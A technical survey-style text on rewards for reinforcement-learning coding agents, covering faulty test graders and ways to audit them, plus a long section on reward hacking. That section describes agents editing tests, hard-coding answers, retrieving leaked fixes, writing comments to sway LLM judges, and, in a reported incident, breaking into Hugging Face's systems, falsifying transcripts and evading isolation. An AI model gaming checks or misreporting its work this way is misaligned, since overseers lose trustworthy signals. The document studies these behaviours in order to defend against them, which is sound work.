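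Executed counterexamples turn a wrong patch that the tests accepted into a new test, which has to pass on the reference fix and fail on the wrong patch. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, 61.9% of model-written tests failed on the reference fix because of faults such as a wrong import path or an assertion that contradicted the documentation. A second model judged whether the tests blocked wrong patches, but it was right in only 31 of the 61 cases that could be settled by running the tests. By running each new test on both the reference fix and the wrong patch, the audit produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in SWE-agent-LM's training data. Comparing 876 patches with their reference fixes to find the wrong ones cost about $46 in model use, or five cents each.

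Checking a new test against several correct patches helps ensure that it doesn't reject correct code. Zhang and colleagues kept a test only if it also accepted the task's other passing patches, apart from those already shown to be wrong. This produced 493 tests for 143 tasks. Another 81 tasks with known false acceptances got no new test, usually because they had no other acceptable patch to check against. Strict checking also discards useful tests. For one task in Pydantic, a data-validation library, it removed four of five candidates, and the remaining test caught only one of the five wrong patches.

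**Human review** takes far more time. Repairing or retiring 480 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks took 404 engineer-hours, about 50 minutes per task. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* instructed a model to look for loopholes in 100 tasks sampled from the revised version, and the model still found wrong patches that pass on 23 of them.

**Corrections during training** adjust for wrong labels without changing the tasks. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) uses a small language model to recheck maths answers that a fixed rule has rejected. The trainer uses the results to estimate how often the rule rejects correct answers, then adjusts the update accordingly. Gupta and Joshi report a gain of 1.2 to 2.8 points. The method assumes that the rule is equally likely to reject any correct answer, and in a later study it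 failed when the wrong labels followed the model's own typical mistakes.

Using a fully reliable check in some training steps can limit the damage from repeatable errors. When training had levelled off, Egashira and colleagues restored most of the progress by using one in every tenth step. They needed it in every second step to prevent a collapse. Even then, the models usually kept the behaviour that the faulty check wrongly rewarded and combined it with correct answers.

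## Agents that manipulate the check or find its answers

Most of the errors described so far came from graders misjudging honest attempts. An agent can also manipulate the check or find its answers. If nothing prevented it, an agent working on the page-counting bug could earn the full reward by changing the tests so that they always pass, returning stored answers for the inputs the tests use, or copying the developers' fix from a later version of the project.

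GRPO can strongly reinforce such shortcuts on hard tasks. Suppose eight rollouts attempt a bug that the policy can't fix, and one earns a reward of 1 by changing the tests while the others earn 0. The mean reward is 0.125, so the rollout that changed the tests gets an advantage of +0.875. Without tampering, all eight would have earned 0 and the policy would have stayed the same, so the policy can only learn to tamper from this task.

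### Shortcuts to a high score

METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* in 2025. It describes models that changed tests or scoring code, and others that obtained the answer used to check their work.

An agent can tamper with the tests, their settings or the program that runs them. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench, where a patch can add a settings file that overwrites the reported result of every test. The report is then false even though the tests are still correct.

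In special-casing, an agent fits its code to the known tests without changing the grader. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a similar shortcut in a patch by OpenAI's o4-mini. An assertion in the program was reported to fail under certain conditions, and the model commented it out instead of fixing the cause.

An agent can also find the answer, since the reference fix may be in the repository's later history, in a newer release or on the web. Houlamy and colleagues recount another case, in which a model retrieved an answer that the scorer had already calculated and stored in memory.

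If a language model is the judge, the agent can write text to influence it, such as a comment in the patch claiming that all tests pass. The agent has more opportunities to do this with a reviewer like SWE-RM, which reads the whole record of an attempt, than with R4P, which reads only the issue and the patches.

### What each skill's grader has to protect

| Skill | The policy must not read | The policy must not change |
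|---|---|---|
| Test generation | the mutants used for scoring | the reference program, the mutants, the test runner, the record of kills |
| Bug reproduction | the reference fix, the developers' tests, later versions of the project, the labels of candidate patches | either version of the program, the test runner, the results of the two runs |
| Code review | the stored label, the hidden tests and their results, the reference fix, later discussion of the patch | the patch, the label, the program that reads the verdict |

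In test generation and bug reproduction, the policy's test is a program, so the grader must also limit what the test can do while it runs. A test that can read the source code could check whether the text has changed instead of what the program does. It would pass on the reference program and fail on every mutant, for a mutation score of 1. A test that fails on the original source and passes after any change would satisfy the fail-to-pass check on any issue.

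The grader can expose both tests by adding a comment to the program, which doesn't change its behaviour, and running them again. A legitimate test gives the same result, but a test that looks for changes in the text doesn't. ExecCritic's candidate patches also help with bug reproduction. The reverse test accepts every patch, correct or wrong, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5 and its reward is 0.2 instead of 1.

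The two runs of the fail-to-pass check also need separate, fresh environments, because otherwise a test could leave a file in the first run that makes it pass in the second. Houlamy and colleagues found this kind of weakness in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. One task requires a program that works in both Python and C. Its tests run the Python side first, so that code can replace the compiled C program with one that prints the expected answer.

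### How often agents take shortcuts

CAISI's results from late 2025 suggest that successful cheating was rare. CAISI searched the records of five models on 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with one attempt per task. The model o3 solved two tasks after reading a newer version of the code, and o4-mini passed five with patches that satisfied the tests without really fixing the issue. All five models edited test files, o4-mini on eight tasks and the others on one or two each. These edits had no effect because the grader restores the original test files before grading. CAISI notes that its search may have missed some cases.

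An audit by NVIDIA researchers found far more. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, ran three open models three times on each of 300 tasks in nine programming languages. They removed later commits from the repositories and tested the agents with and without internet access. In another version, they added an instruction to work out the solution independently. The table gives percentages of all runs:

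| Model | Conditions | Tried a shortcut | Solved with help from a shortcut | Solved in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | internet | 60.7% | 35.7% | 80.6% |
| | no internet | 58.7% | 15.2% | 71.2% |
| | internet and instruction | 14.2% | 2.9% | 73.4% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | internet | 84.7% | 63.9% | 87.7% |
| | no internet | 83.3% | 18.6% | 75.1% |
| | internet and instruction | 9.8% | 2.9% | 75.3% |
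| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | internet | 90.1% | 72.1% | 89.6% |
| | no internet | 91.0% | 26.3% | 76.9% |
| | internet and instruction | 13.8% | 5.7% | 76.9% |

Cutting off the internet hardly changed how often the agents tried to take shortcuts, but they succeeded less often. The instruction made them try less often. GLM-5.3-Flash had used a shortcut and reached a solution in 63.9% of all its runs, yet its total success rate fell by only 12.4 points with the instruction. It could apparently have solved most of those tasks without a shortcut. In training, the reward would still have reinforced the shortcut.

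Agents also looked for answers on DeepSWE, a benchmark of original tasks, where there was little to find. Under the standard instructions, they tried a shortcut in 55.5% to 89.1% of runs, but a shortcut helped them solve the task in at most 7.7%.

The three language models that the audit was testing also identified the shortcuts, by majority vote. When people checked a sample of Qwen's runs, they agreed with the vote on 87.8% of verdicts about attempts and 82.3% of verdicts about success.

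Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested whether agents still search for the answer when it is unavailable. Eight models, including versions of DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi, attempted each of 20 hard tasks from large projects such as Linux three times. They had no internet access, and Gui had removed all later commits. Nearly every model still searched for the fix, and this happened on all but two of the tasks, both among the easier ones. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash remembered that a fix existed and tried to download it. When that failed, it worked out a fix from the code. Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui ran as a baseline, made no clear attempt to find the existing fixes.

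Gui concludes that the models learned to search because their training environments leaked answers. This is plausible, but Gui didn't train any models to test it. The count is also broad, since it includes listing the system's library folders in the most severe category.

The results vary so much partly because the studies define cheating differently. Ludwig and colleagues count it as cheating when an agent reconstructs code from its memory of the real fix, while Gui treats this as honest work. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, counts an attempt only if the commands themselves show that the agent was trying to cheat, and people check every finding. CAISI's figures also come from older models and a different benchmark, so they don't show how much cheating has increased.

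METR's results also point to cheating on difficult tasks. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes METR's assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, 16% of the successful runs on METR's hardest tasks involved cheating.

### How cheating changes a capability estimate

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent set-up. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats such runs:

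| Runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Leaving out the runs with cheating removes all the data for several long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

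A trainer faces the same choice when scoring a rollout. Counting detected cheating as failure teaches the policy to avoid it, excluding the rollout gives no signal, and counting the cheating as success reinforces it. Undetected cheating counts as success under all three rules.

### What the agents in the Hugging Face incident were after

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The tasks came from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a known software fault and retrieve a secret string as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given those tasks often started looking for ways to cheat.

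METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the scorer worked, not at stealing answer keys. The agents had already found a way to produce the secret strings, but they assumed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. So they looked for ways to fool that check, which OpenAI had apparently never implemented.

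An agent can therefore still have reasons to attack a grader when the answers are hidden. A safer grader remains secure even if the agent knows exactly how the grading works.

### Whether reward hacking spreads to other behaviour

Reward hacking could also affect how a model behaves outside coding. Anthropic researchers reported such an effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). Emergent misalignment is harmful or deceptive behaviour that appears in other situations after a model is trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour.

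Teaching a model beforehand that reward hacking is compatible with being well behaved might reduce the effect that learning to hack has on its other behaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested this by training a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents with that message, and then training it by reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The model could pass the tests by ending the program before they ran or by returning the expected answers for known inputs. For comparison, other models trained on a version with these loopholes closed. The documents did not prevent emergent misalignment. Honest solutions fail incorrect tests, so this set-up pushes a model towards cheating much more strongly than ordinary training tasks do.

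Models can also learn reward hacking in the imitation stage that often comes before reinforcement learning. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and Khan, 2026) used an arithmetic puzzle in which the test result could be compared with the true answer. Models learned to hack when as little as 1% of the attempts they imitated contained hacking. Reinforcement learning then made the hacking more common and spread it to other kinds of task. Keeping only the attempts that pass the tests doesn't remove such examples, because successful hacks pass too.

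Khalifa and Khan's result is about cheating spreading to new tasks, which is narrower than emergent misalignment. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol both cheat and conceal misbehaviour, but that doesn't show that one caused the other.

### Separating the grader from the agent's code

Restoring the test files before grading defeats simple edits, as CAISI found, but the agent's code still runs during the tests and can interfere with their results. Houlamy and colleagues built SplitBench to deal with this:

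1. The agent works in its own environment and then stops.
2. SplitBench copies the files that the agent changed, but only from the folders meant for its work.
3. It adds these files to a fresh copy of the original project.
4. A program there runs the agent's code on the test inputs and returns the outputs.
5. A separate grader, outside that environment, compares the outputs with the expected answers.

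In one task, the agent extends a small programming language so that `"abcdef"[::2]` returns every second letter. The test environment receives this expression but not the answer, "ace", which only the grader has. A false report that the tests passed has no effect, because the grader checks the value itself.

Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 of 202 tasks from Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE for SplitBench. Its verdicts matched those of the original graders in 98.7% of 1,374 comparisons. While converting the tasks, they ran 429 attacks designed for those tasks. The original graders accepted 230 of the attacks, and SplitBench accepted none.

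They then had Claude Opus 5.5 attack each task with full knowledge of the grading code but not of the expected answers. SplitBench rejected 126 of the 168 attempts that finished. Of the 42 that passed, 33 exploited weak tests that came with the original task. For example, one task required the agent to count the tokens in a dataset, but the test checked only that the right number appeared somewhere in the file, so the attacker wrote every number below ten million. Another five attempts used public answers, one exploited a conversion error, and three faked the requested feature.

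One of the three fakes shows a limit of judging code only by its outputs. The task was to add certain statistics to a data library, and the attacker's code passed the calls on to another library that already implemented those statistics. The outputs were right, although the agent hadn't written the feature.

No attack succeeded through a flaw in SplitBench itself, but the attacker was told not to escape its container, so the experiment didn't test whether it could. SplitBench also can't grade some tasks, such as meeting a speed target or providing a running service. For 87 of the 112 converted DeepSWE tasks, it still relies on the original test runner's report of whether existing features work. The agent's code could forge that report, though the tests of the new feature would still apply.

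The method is harder to apply to test generation and bug reproduction because the agent's code is itself the test and returns a pass or a fail. The grader can avoid this problem if it takes an input and an expected output from the agent, as *ATGEN* does, and compares the program's output with the expected one itself. The agent's code then never runs during grading, so it can't read the program's source or alter the results. However, many repository tests need more set-up than this format allows.

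### Separate agents, new mutants and second checks

Another defence is to split the work between agents, as ExecCritic does to keep the repair agent from weakening the test. But separation can fail. In the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 agents exchanged messages through a shared service for installing software, even though they were supposed to work alone.

Mutants held out of training reveal tests that fit only the training mutants. They revealed such tests when Mohsin and colleagues trained with fixed operators alone. But a test that compares the source text with the original also kills the held-out mutants, so the grader still needs the copy with only a comment changed to catch it.

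Requiring a patch to pass several checks helps if the checks make different mistakes. Suppose each of two checks accepts 90% of correct patches and 20% of wrong ones. If their errors are independent, requiring both lets through 81% of correct patches and 4% of wrong ones, so the gap between the two rates grows from 70 to 77 percentage points. If they make exactly the same errors, the second check adds nothing. An agent that tampers with the test runner can defeat every check that uses that runner, so independent checks need separate environments.

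### Inspecting high-scoring rollouts

A trainer can also inspect the records of successful attempts. Reading them all by hand takes too long, so CAISI has language models search them, using a list of known forms of cheating for each benchmark and examples of what does and doesn't count. People then check the successful attempts that the models flag.

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tests how well language models detect reward hacks. Its dataset, TRACE, has 517 records of coding sessions, of which 249 are honest and the rest contain at least one of 54 kinds of reward hack. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the sessions, and three software engineers checked them and rejected about a fifth.

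The detectors had to say which sessions contained a hack. Their score is a macro F1, calculated in two steps:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

macro F1 = (F1 for hacks + F1 for honest sessions) / 2

A hack detector's precision is the share of flagged sessions that contain a hack, and its recall is the share of hacked sessions that it flags. GPT-5.2, the best detector, scored 45% when it read one session at a time and 63% when it could compare several. The 45% is poor, since a coin flip would score about 50% on the full collection. When Claude Opus 4.5 read one session at a time, it flagged no clean sessions but missed most of the hacks.

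The models were better at recognising changes to tests than hacks that depend on context, such as using leaked information or misusing a tool. They often accepted a hack if the user had approved the result or the agent had openly described what it was doing. An agent could exploit this by presenting its shortcut as a reasonable choice. Using more models as judges might not help much, since the three best gave the same answer in 90.9% of cases.

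GRPO already produces several attempts at each task, so a trainer could have the detector compare them. But Deshpande and colleagues found that models identified the type of hack less accurately when more of the sessions they compared were hacked. A detector might therefore be least accurate once a policy uses a hack in most of its rollouts, which is when the trainer most needs to find it.

Agents can also falsify the record of what they did. In the Hugging Face incident, METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though only on a small scale. Houlamy and colleagues therefore keep a separate record of every request to the model, which the agent can't edit. They also recommend that people decide what to do about suspicious attempts, because an agent's own account could mislead an automatic judge.

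Penalising the policy for hacks that a detector finds may also teach it to hide its hacks instead of giving them up, because the penalty lowers the reward only for hacks the detector recognises. For this reason, METR considers it a good sign that OpenAI doesn't train its models on whether their written reasoning looks acceptable. It also warns that a future model that visibly misbehaves much less could be a cause for concern, since it might have learned to avoid detection.

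## Training on full-task success alone

For each narrow reward, a designer has to choose a skill and build a grader for it. A full-task reward requires neither step, since it depends only on whether the final patch passes the hidden tests.

### The case for a single reward

A full-task reward measures the result that users want, so the agent gets no reward for a test that kills many mutants but doesn't help the repair. Designers also don't need a theory of which skills matter. If writing a reproduction test helps in one project and wastes time in another, the agent can learn to write one only where it helps, whereas a reward for reproduction tests would encourage them everywhere. The agent can also find a procedure that its designers never considered.

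Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), which is distinct from the DeepSWE benchmark in the previous section, describes an agent trained this way. Together AI and the Agentica team trained the language model Qwen3-32B on about 4,500 tasks from R2E-Gym, leaving out projects that also appear in SWE-bench Verified. At each training step, the policy attempted 64 tasks eight times each. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if its patch passed a selection of the hidden tests within five minutes. The training had no imitation stage and no reward for intermediate steps. It took six days on 64 Nvidia H100 processors, or about 9,200 processor-hours.

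After 200 training steps, the agent solved 42.2% of SWE-bench Verified at the first attempt, up from 23%. When it made 16 attempts per task, at least one was correct for 71% of tasks. Using a reviewer model and generated tests to pick one attempt gave a correct solution for 59%. SWE-agent-LM-32B, which learned by imitating a stronger model, solved 40.2% at the first attempt. Training on test results alone therefore worked about as well as imitating a stronger model, though the two agents used different tools and started from different models.

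DeepSWE also picked up habits that nobody rewarded directly. It considered edge cases and looked for the project's existing tests before submitting. It used about 2,000 reasoning tokens on a step such as locating the bug, and 100 to 200 on routine steps such as searching a file. These observations support the argument for leaving the procedure to the agent, but Jain (2026), in *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents*, calls them anecdotes. Jain, who helped develop DeepSWE, also notes that the published results don't separate the effects of the team's changes to GRPO.

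### How often a group contains both outcomes

One cost of the full-task reward is a sparse signal, because GRPO learns only from mixed groups, which contain both successes and failures. If each of k rollouts succeeds with probability p, then:

chance of a mixed group = 1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ

With k = 8 and p = 0.05, all eight rollouts fail with probability 0.95⁸, or 0.66, and they almost never all succeed, so about 34% of groups are mixed. At p = 0.4, all eight fail with probability 0.017 and all succeed with probability 0.001, so about 98% of groups are mixed.

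| Chance of success per rollout | Mixed groups, 8 rollouts | Mixed groups, 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 15% |
| 5% | 34% | 56% |
| 20% | 83% | 97% |
| 40% | 98% | over 99% |

If DeepSWE's policy had solved every task 5% of the time, about 42 of the 64 groups in each step, or roughly 340 of 512 rollouts, would have contained only failures and provided no training signal. Larger groups more often contain both successes and failures, but doubling the group size also doubles the computation.

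The formula is too optimistic when given a model's average success rate, because successes cluster on the easier tasks. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) reports that its starting model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, solved 11.4% of SWE-bench Verified on the first attempt. If every task had this chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one success on 70% of tasks. The actual figure was 31%, so all ten attempts failed on more than two-thirds of the tasks.

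In the worst case, the model never earns a reward and learns nothing. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which the reward stayed at 0 for 156 training steps because the model could not do the task. Giving credit for individual steps of the task doesn't necessarily help. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested four training methods on a path-finding puzzle that the starting model never solved, and all four failed. Two of the methods estimate the value of each intermediate step by continuing from it many times and counting the successes, but no continuation succeeded, so there were no successes to count. All four methods solved an easier version of the puzzle that the starting model sometimes solved.

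Some all-failure groups come from faulty tests rather than hard tasks. When Zhang and colleagues trained on the original SWE-Gym tasks, every attempt failed in 20.7% of groups, and more than two-thirds of these groups came from tasks whose tests reject correct patches. When the researchers regraded 3,613 failed attempts at such tasks without the faulty assertions, 706 passed.

### Choosing the tasks and the starting model

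A trainer can get more mixed groups by choosing tasks of suitable difficulty. Golubev and colleagues trained in two stages, and before the second they removed tasks that the policy already solved two-thirds of the time and tasks it had never solved. *TreeFlex* (2026) kept only tasks on which earlier rollouts had both succeeded and failed. This left 217 of 500 SWE-Gym tasks for one agent design and 191 for another, with 250 tasks kept for at least one of the two.

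The right tasks therefore depend on the agent and change as it improves. A task the policy never solves today may be the most useful one a hundred training steps later, so a trainer who filters only once may discard the tasks the agent could later learn the most from.

Selecting tasks of medium difficulty is also not enough by itself. *Socratic-SWE* (2026) compared several ways of selecting tasks. Choosing the hardest did worst, because every rollout failed. Choosing tasks with a success rate near 50% did better, but many of these depended on obscure details of a library, and the agent occasionally solved them by luck without learning anything it could use elsewhere. The best method also favoured tasks similar to those the agent would later have to perform. It scored 1.6 points higher than selecting for medium difficulty and 3 points higher than selecting the hardest tasks.

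Together AI tried two other task collections, SWE-Smith and SWE-Gym, but the agent improved little, and often none of its attempts at a task succeeded. R2E-Gym worked better. The team attributes this to its tasks, which let the agent progress gradually from easier problems to harder ones. The faulty tests in SWE-Gym may explain part of the difference.

The other remedy is to start from a model that already succeeds often enough. Golubev and colleagues ran their untrained model ten times on each task, kept the 6,548 attempts that passed the tests, and trained the model to imitate them. Many of the model's failures came from badly formatted commands, so they also excluded the steps that caused formatting errors. This training raised first-attempt success from 11.4% to 20.5% and the share of tasks solved at least once in ten attempts from 31% to 43%, so reinforcement learning started with more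 mixed groups.

DeepSWE started at 23% without this stage. When the team first trained Qwen3-32B to imitate attempts by Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4, reinforcement learning stopped helping after about 100 steps, and the resulting agents were no better. When Tao and colleagues trained a test writer, they also found that imitating two different sets of attempts could give similar scores at first but very different gains later. Initial success rate alone therefore isn't enough to choose a starting model.

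A trainer can also create more chances of success on the same task. *FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu et al., 2026) lets the policy try again after each failed attempt. The second attempt starts from the original repository, but the policy also sees its failed patch and the test output. Each attempt keeps its own reward, and GRPO compares all the attempts as one group. This training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's first-attempt success from 27.9% to 41.7%, while ordinary GRPO raised it to 38.9%. The extra attempts during training may explain some of the 2.8-point difference.

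The experiment also qualifies the argument that an agent will find its own procedure, because the policy had to be trained with failure reports before it could use them well. After ordinary GRPO, a second attempt that used the failure report was less successful than starting again without it, but after training with second attempts it was more successful.

### One score for every step

The second cost is poor credit assignment: since every step of a rollout gets the same advantage, the reward doesn't identify which steps helped. In an invented example, the agent attempts the page-counting bug four times and succeeds once. The table shows the successful rollout and one of the three failures:

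| | Successful rollout | Failed rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | finds the function | finds the function |
| Step 2 | writes a test that checks only that the result is a whole number | writes a test for 20 and 21 items |
| Step 3 | guesses the right formula | works out the right formula and runs the test |
| Step 4 | submits the patch | "tidies" another function, breaks a feature and submits |
| Reward | 1 | 0 |
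| Advantage of every step | +0.75 | −0.25 |

The update reinforces the useless test and discourages the good one. It also reinforces step 1 in one run and discourages it in the other, although the agent did the same thing both times.

Such accidents average out over many rollouts if good tests do lead to more repairs, but this can take a lot of data. Suppose that attempts with a good test succeed 50% of the time and those with a bad test 40%. With n attempts of each kind, the random error in the measured difference is about 0.7/√n. The trainer needs about 200 attempts of each kind for the 10-point difference to be twice this error. Real rollouts also contain many more decisions. In one training run of 9,600 rollouts, the average rollout had 47 turns.

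Lucky successes can destabilise training. An agent may produce a correct patch early, fail to recognise it, and keep editing files until it runs out of time. If the patch still passes, the training update reinforces the pointless edits too. Together AI therefore excluded rollouts that reached a limit on time, length or number of steps. In a test with a 14-billion-parameter model, the training reward collapsed without this filter and kept improving with it.

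Golubev and colleagues warn that such filters can keep an agent from learning to avoid loops, because their longest rollouts often came from an agent stuck in one and the agent can't learn from rollouts the trainer drops. They instead used a penalty that grows from 0 at a chosen number of steps to 1 at the step limit, where even a correct patch earns nothing. The penalty handles both problems, but it also discourages long attempts at tasks that need them.

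With a 0-or-1 reward, a wrong patch and giving up both earn 0, so the agent loses nothing by guessing. Golubev and colleagues note that this teaches it to act confidently even when it probably has no solution. A developer would often prefer an agent that admits it is stuck.

*SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much improving credit assignment can help. After each edit, a copy of the environment runs the hidden tests. The step earns credit if more fail-to-pass tests pass and loses credit if it breaks existing features. The agent also earns a little credit for opening files that the reference fix changes. Earlier steps receive a small share of later credit, and all this step-level credit is added to the advantage from the final result.

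| Training | SWE-bench Verified | Average turns per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 80 |
| GRPO, final result only | 58.2% | 114 |
| SWE-MILE without credit for progress | 59.4% | 116 |
| SWE-MILE | 63.8% | 82 |

The last two rows give the fairest comparison. Credit for progress added 4.4 points, and the agent needed about 30% fewer turns. But not every reward for steps helps. A method that rewards correct formatting and tool choice reached 57.9%, no better than GRPO. *SWE-TRACE* (2026), which scores the agent's steps against written criteria for each task, reached 60.5% in the same comparison.

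Even SWE-MILE gives the useless test and the good test in the example almost the same credit, because both rollouts write the test just before the repair. A repair that makes all the fail-to-pass tests pass is worth 0.2, and the step before it receives 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.2, or about 0.04.

### Similarity to the reference fix

Running tests for every attempt requires a working environment for every task. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by comparing the agent's patch with the reference fix as text. A badly formatted answer receives −1, and any other answer receives a similarity score from 0 to 1, calculated by a standard Python function that finds matching stretches of text. The researchers could therefore draw on about 11 million cleaned pull requests without building environments for them.

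The similarity score is also less sparse. When Wei and colleagues gave a reward of 1 only for an exact copy of the reference fix, the average reward was still close to 0 at the end of training. They tested each model by giving it the files that needed changing and letting it write one patch. The model trained with the similarity reward solved 34.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 29.0% for the one trained with the exact-match reward. The untrained model solved 5.4%, but only 12.2% of its answers had the right format, so much of the gain came from learning the format.

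The price, as with any textual similarity, is that a wrong patch can score higher than a correct one. If the function compares two page-counting formulas with the reference, `(total + size - 1) // size`, the scores are:

| Formula | Correct? | Similarity | Advantage in a group of these two |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(total + size) // size` | no | 0.92 | +0.13 |
| `-(-total // size)` | yes | 0.65 | −0.13 |

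GRPO would reinforce the bug and discourage the repair. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may keep the policy from exploring different but equivalent solutions. The freedom to find such solutions is one of the main advantages of a full-task reward.

The best-known result from *SWE-RL*, 41.0% on SWE-bench Verified, is not comparable with DeepSWE's 42.2% because SWE-RL's model wrote 500 patches per issue and the system used up to 30 generated tests to help choose one. With 20 patches per issue, SWE-RL's score was 33.6%.

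### Scores since 2025

The table shows first-attempt success on SWE-bench Verified before and after training on the final test result. Some of the systems in it added small penalties for length or bad formatting.

| System | Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, 2025 | Qwen3-32B | 23% | 42.2% |
| Golubev and colleagues, 2025 | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 11.4%, or 20.5% after imitation | 39.0% |
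| GRPO in *FC-SWE*, 2026 | Qwen3.5-4B | 27.9% | 38.9% |
| GRPO in *SWE-MILE*, 2026 | not comparable in size | 53.6% | 58.2% |

Golubev and colleagues also tested their agent on newer GitHub issues that were not in its training data. After the imitation stage, reinforcement learning raised the agent's score from 22.5% to 35.0% on issues from May 2025 and from 21.0% to 31.7% on issues from June. These gains are smaller than the 18.5-point gain on SWE-bench Verified, but they show that the agent's improvement extended beyond that benchmark. The second stage of training, which used a longer context and harder tasks, added 3.3 points on SWE-bench Verified and made no clear difference on the newer issues.

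The best scores are now far above those from 2025. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 96.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 79.2% on SWE-bench Pro, according to scores that Cui and colleagues collected. Small models have improved too. Before any of this training, Qwen3.5-4B scored higher than DeepSWE's starting model did in 2025, although it has only an eighth of the parameters.

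## What narrow rewards add to full-task success

A narrow reward is worth adding to a full-task reward only if the agent completes more tasks than it would after the same training on full-task success alone, or gains another ability developers value, such as telling its good patches from its bad ones.

### What a fair comparison needs

The two agents should start from the same model, train on the same tasks with the same number of updates and the same compute, and be tested on tasks neither has seen. A mismatch in any of these can affect the results as much as the reward does. Mohsin and colleagues found that one reward raised first-attempt success by 7.8 percentage points when training started from a model that had imitated recorded attempts, but by 4.0 points when it started from the untrained model. Sampling six rollouts per issue instead of four added 1.5 points.

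Compute is hard to match in these comparisons because most narrow rewards take extra compute to calculate. Running eight mutants for every patch, for example, uses machine time that could go to more rollouts, so a strict comparison would give the full-task agent those extra rollouts.

The test set must also be large enough to distinguish the agents being compared. If an agent solves a share p of n tasks, the standard error (the typical random error in that share) is √(p(1 − p)/n). For an agent that solves 43% of 270 tasks, the standard error is 3.0 percentage points. Two agents tested on separate sets would each need about 1,700 tasks for a gap of 3.4 points between them to be twice its standard error. Fewer tasks are enough if both agents attempt the same ones, because easy and hard tasks then affect both scores alike.

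Scores from different papers rarely meet these conditions. Mohsin and colleagues list seven systems built on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, with first-attempt scores on SWE-bench Verified from 10.6% to 25.8%. They use six different agent designs, so their ranking is weak evidence of which reward worked best.

### One reward for repair and verification

Mohsin and colleagues combine both kinds of reward in one training run. The policy fixes an issue and writes a test for its own patch, and the whole attempt earns:

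reward = 3.0 × correctness + 1.0 × verification + 0.4 × edit + 0.2 × process

| Term | What earns it | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | a patch that passes the hidden tests | 0 or 1 |
| Verification | a test that detects wrong programs and judges the agent's own patch correctly | −0.5 to 1.5 |
| Edit | a change in a plausible place, and in a different place from the other rollouts | 0 to 1 |
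| Process | reproducing the bug before editing | 0 to 1 |

For the verification term, the grader collects programs that fail the hidden tests. Some are variants of the agent's patch, and others are patches from different rollouts on the same issue.

verification = share of wrong programs detected + 0.5 if the test detects all of them − penalty for a wrong verdict

As before, the penalty is 0.5 for accepting a wrong patch and 0.25 for rejecting a correct one.

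The weight of 3.0 keeps the other terms from outweighing correctness. Those terms add at most 1.5 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 2.1, which is the most an attempt with a wrong patch can earn. They subtract at most 0.5, but 0.25 of that is the penalty for accepting a wrong patch. An attempt with a correct patch can't incur that penalty, so it earns at least 2.75. If the weight were 1.0, a correct patch with a useless test could earn 0.75, less than the 2.1 possible for a wrong patch with an excellent test.

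Here are four invented attempts at the page-counting bug. In this example, the grader has ten wrong programs. A test covering 20 and 21 items detects all ten, while a test covering only 20 items detects four. Values in the last two columns are divided by the group's standard deviation.

| Patch | Items tested | Correctness × 3 | Verification | Edit and process | Reward | Advantage | Advantage, correctness only |
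|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 20 and 21 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 5.1 | +1.18 | +1 |
| correct | 20 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 4.0 | +0.62 | +1 |
| `total // size` | 20 and 21 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.1 | −0.34 | −1 |
| `total // size` | 20 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | −1.45 | −1 |

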